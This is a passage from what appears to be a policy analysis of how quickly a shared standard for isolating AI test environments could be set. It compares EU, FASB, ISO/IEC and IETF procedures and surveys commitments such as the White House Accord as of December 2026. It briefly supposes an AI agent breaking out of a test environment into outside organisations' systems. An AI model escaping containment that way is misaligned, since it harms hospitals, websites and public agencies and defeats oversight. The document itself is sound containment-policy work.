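| Expert drafting | EU code of practice: 107 days from the invitation to the first draft, 345 to the final text | November 2026 | July 2027 |
| Task force and board | FASB's debt project: 161 days to the draft, 287 to the vote to finalise | January 2027 | May 2027 |
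| ISO/IEC specification, then a full standard | 13 weeks for an outside group to write it (an assumption), 8 for the ballot and 6 for publication; then ISO's 18- and 36-month tracks | February 2027 | Between April 2028 and October 2029 |
| Change to an existing ISO/IEC database | 28 weeks | February 2027 | February 2027 |
| IETF working group | Average of three years and four months | Drafts available throughout | December 2029 |

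The ISO/IEC row is based on the committee starting the full standard in August 2026, with a 12-week ballot on the proposal, while the outside group wrote the specification. The database row would apply only if the core had already existed, and it had not. FASB's schedule looks the fastest for a text that went through consultation, but it comes from one narrow accounting question, and the board stopped before issuing the rule. The code of practice is a closer comparison because it dealt with AI and hundreds of organisations took part.

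The procedures would work better together. A regulator could have issued a short interim rule in late August 2026 and invited experts to draft a fuller text at the same time. If the interim rule had been set to expire after 12 months, the experts would have had until August 2027 to replace it, a few weeks longer than the code of practice took. Companies would have had a rule to follow almost from the start, and everyone would have known when the consultation had to end.

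Governments and companies had issued much less than this by early December 2026. There was no public sign of a shared standard for isolating test environments. Australia had announced duties on security and incident reporting but had not introduced the legislation. The Paris Call promised common technical standards but set no deadline.

The White House Accord came closest. Its signatories were due to have internal standards for keeping their models out of other computer systems by 31 January 2027, about a week before an ISO/IEC specification could have been published under the schedule in the table. National bodies from up to 45 countries could have voted on that specification, whereas the public has no guaranteed say in a company's internal standards.

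A company can repair its own test systems without waiting for any of these procedures. A shared standard would mainly help by making other companies do the same and letting outsiders check the result. The drafters could keep some of the technical checks confidential and still consult openly on the core of the standard, including how soon a company must warn an outside organisation that an agent has entered the organisation's systems. Hospitals, websites and public agencies have a strong interest in that question and can answer it without knowing how the test environment works.
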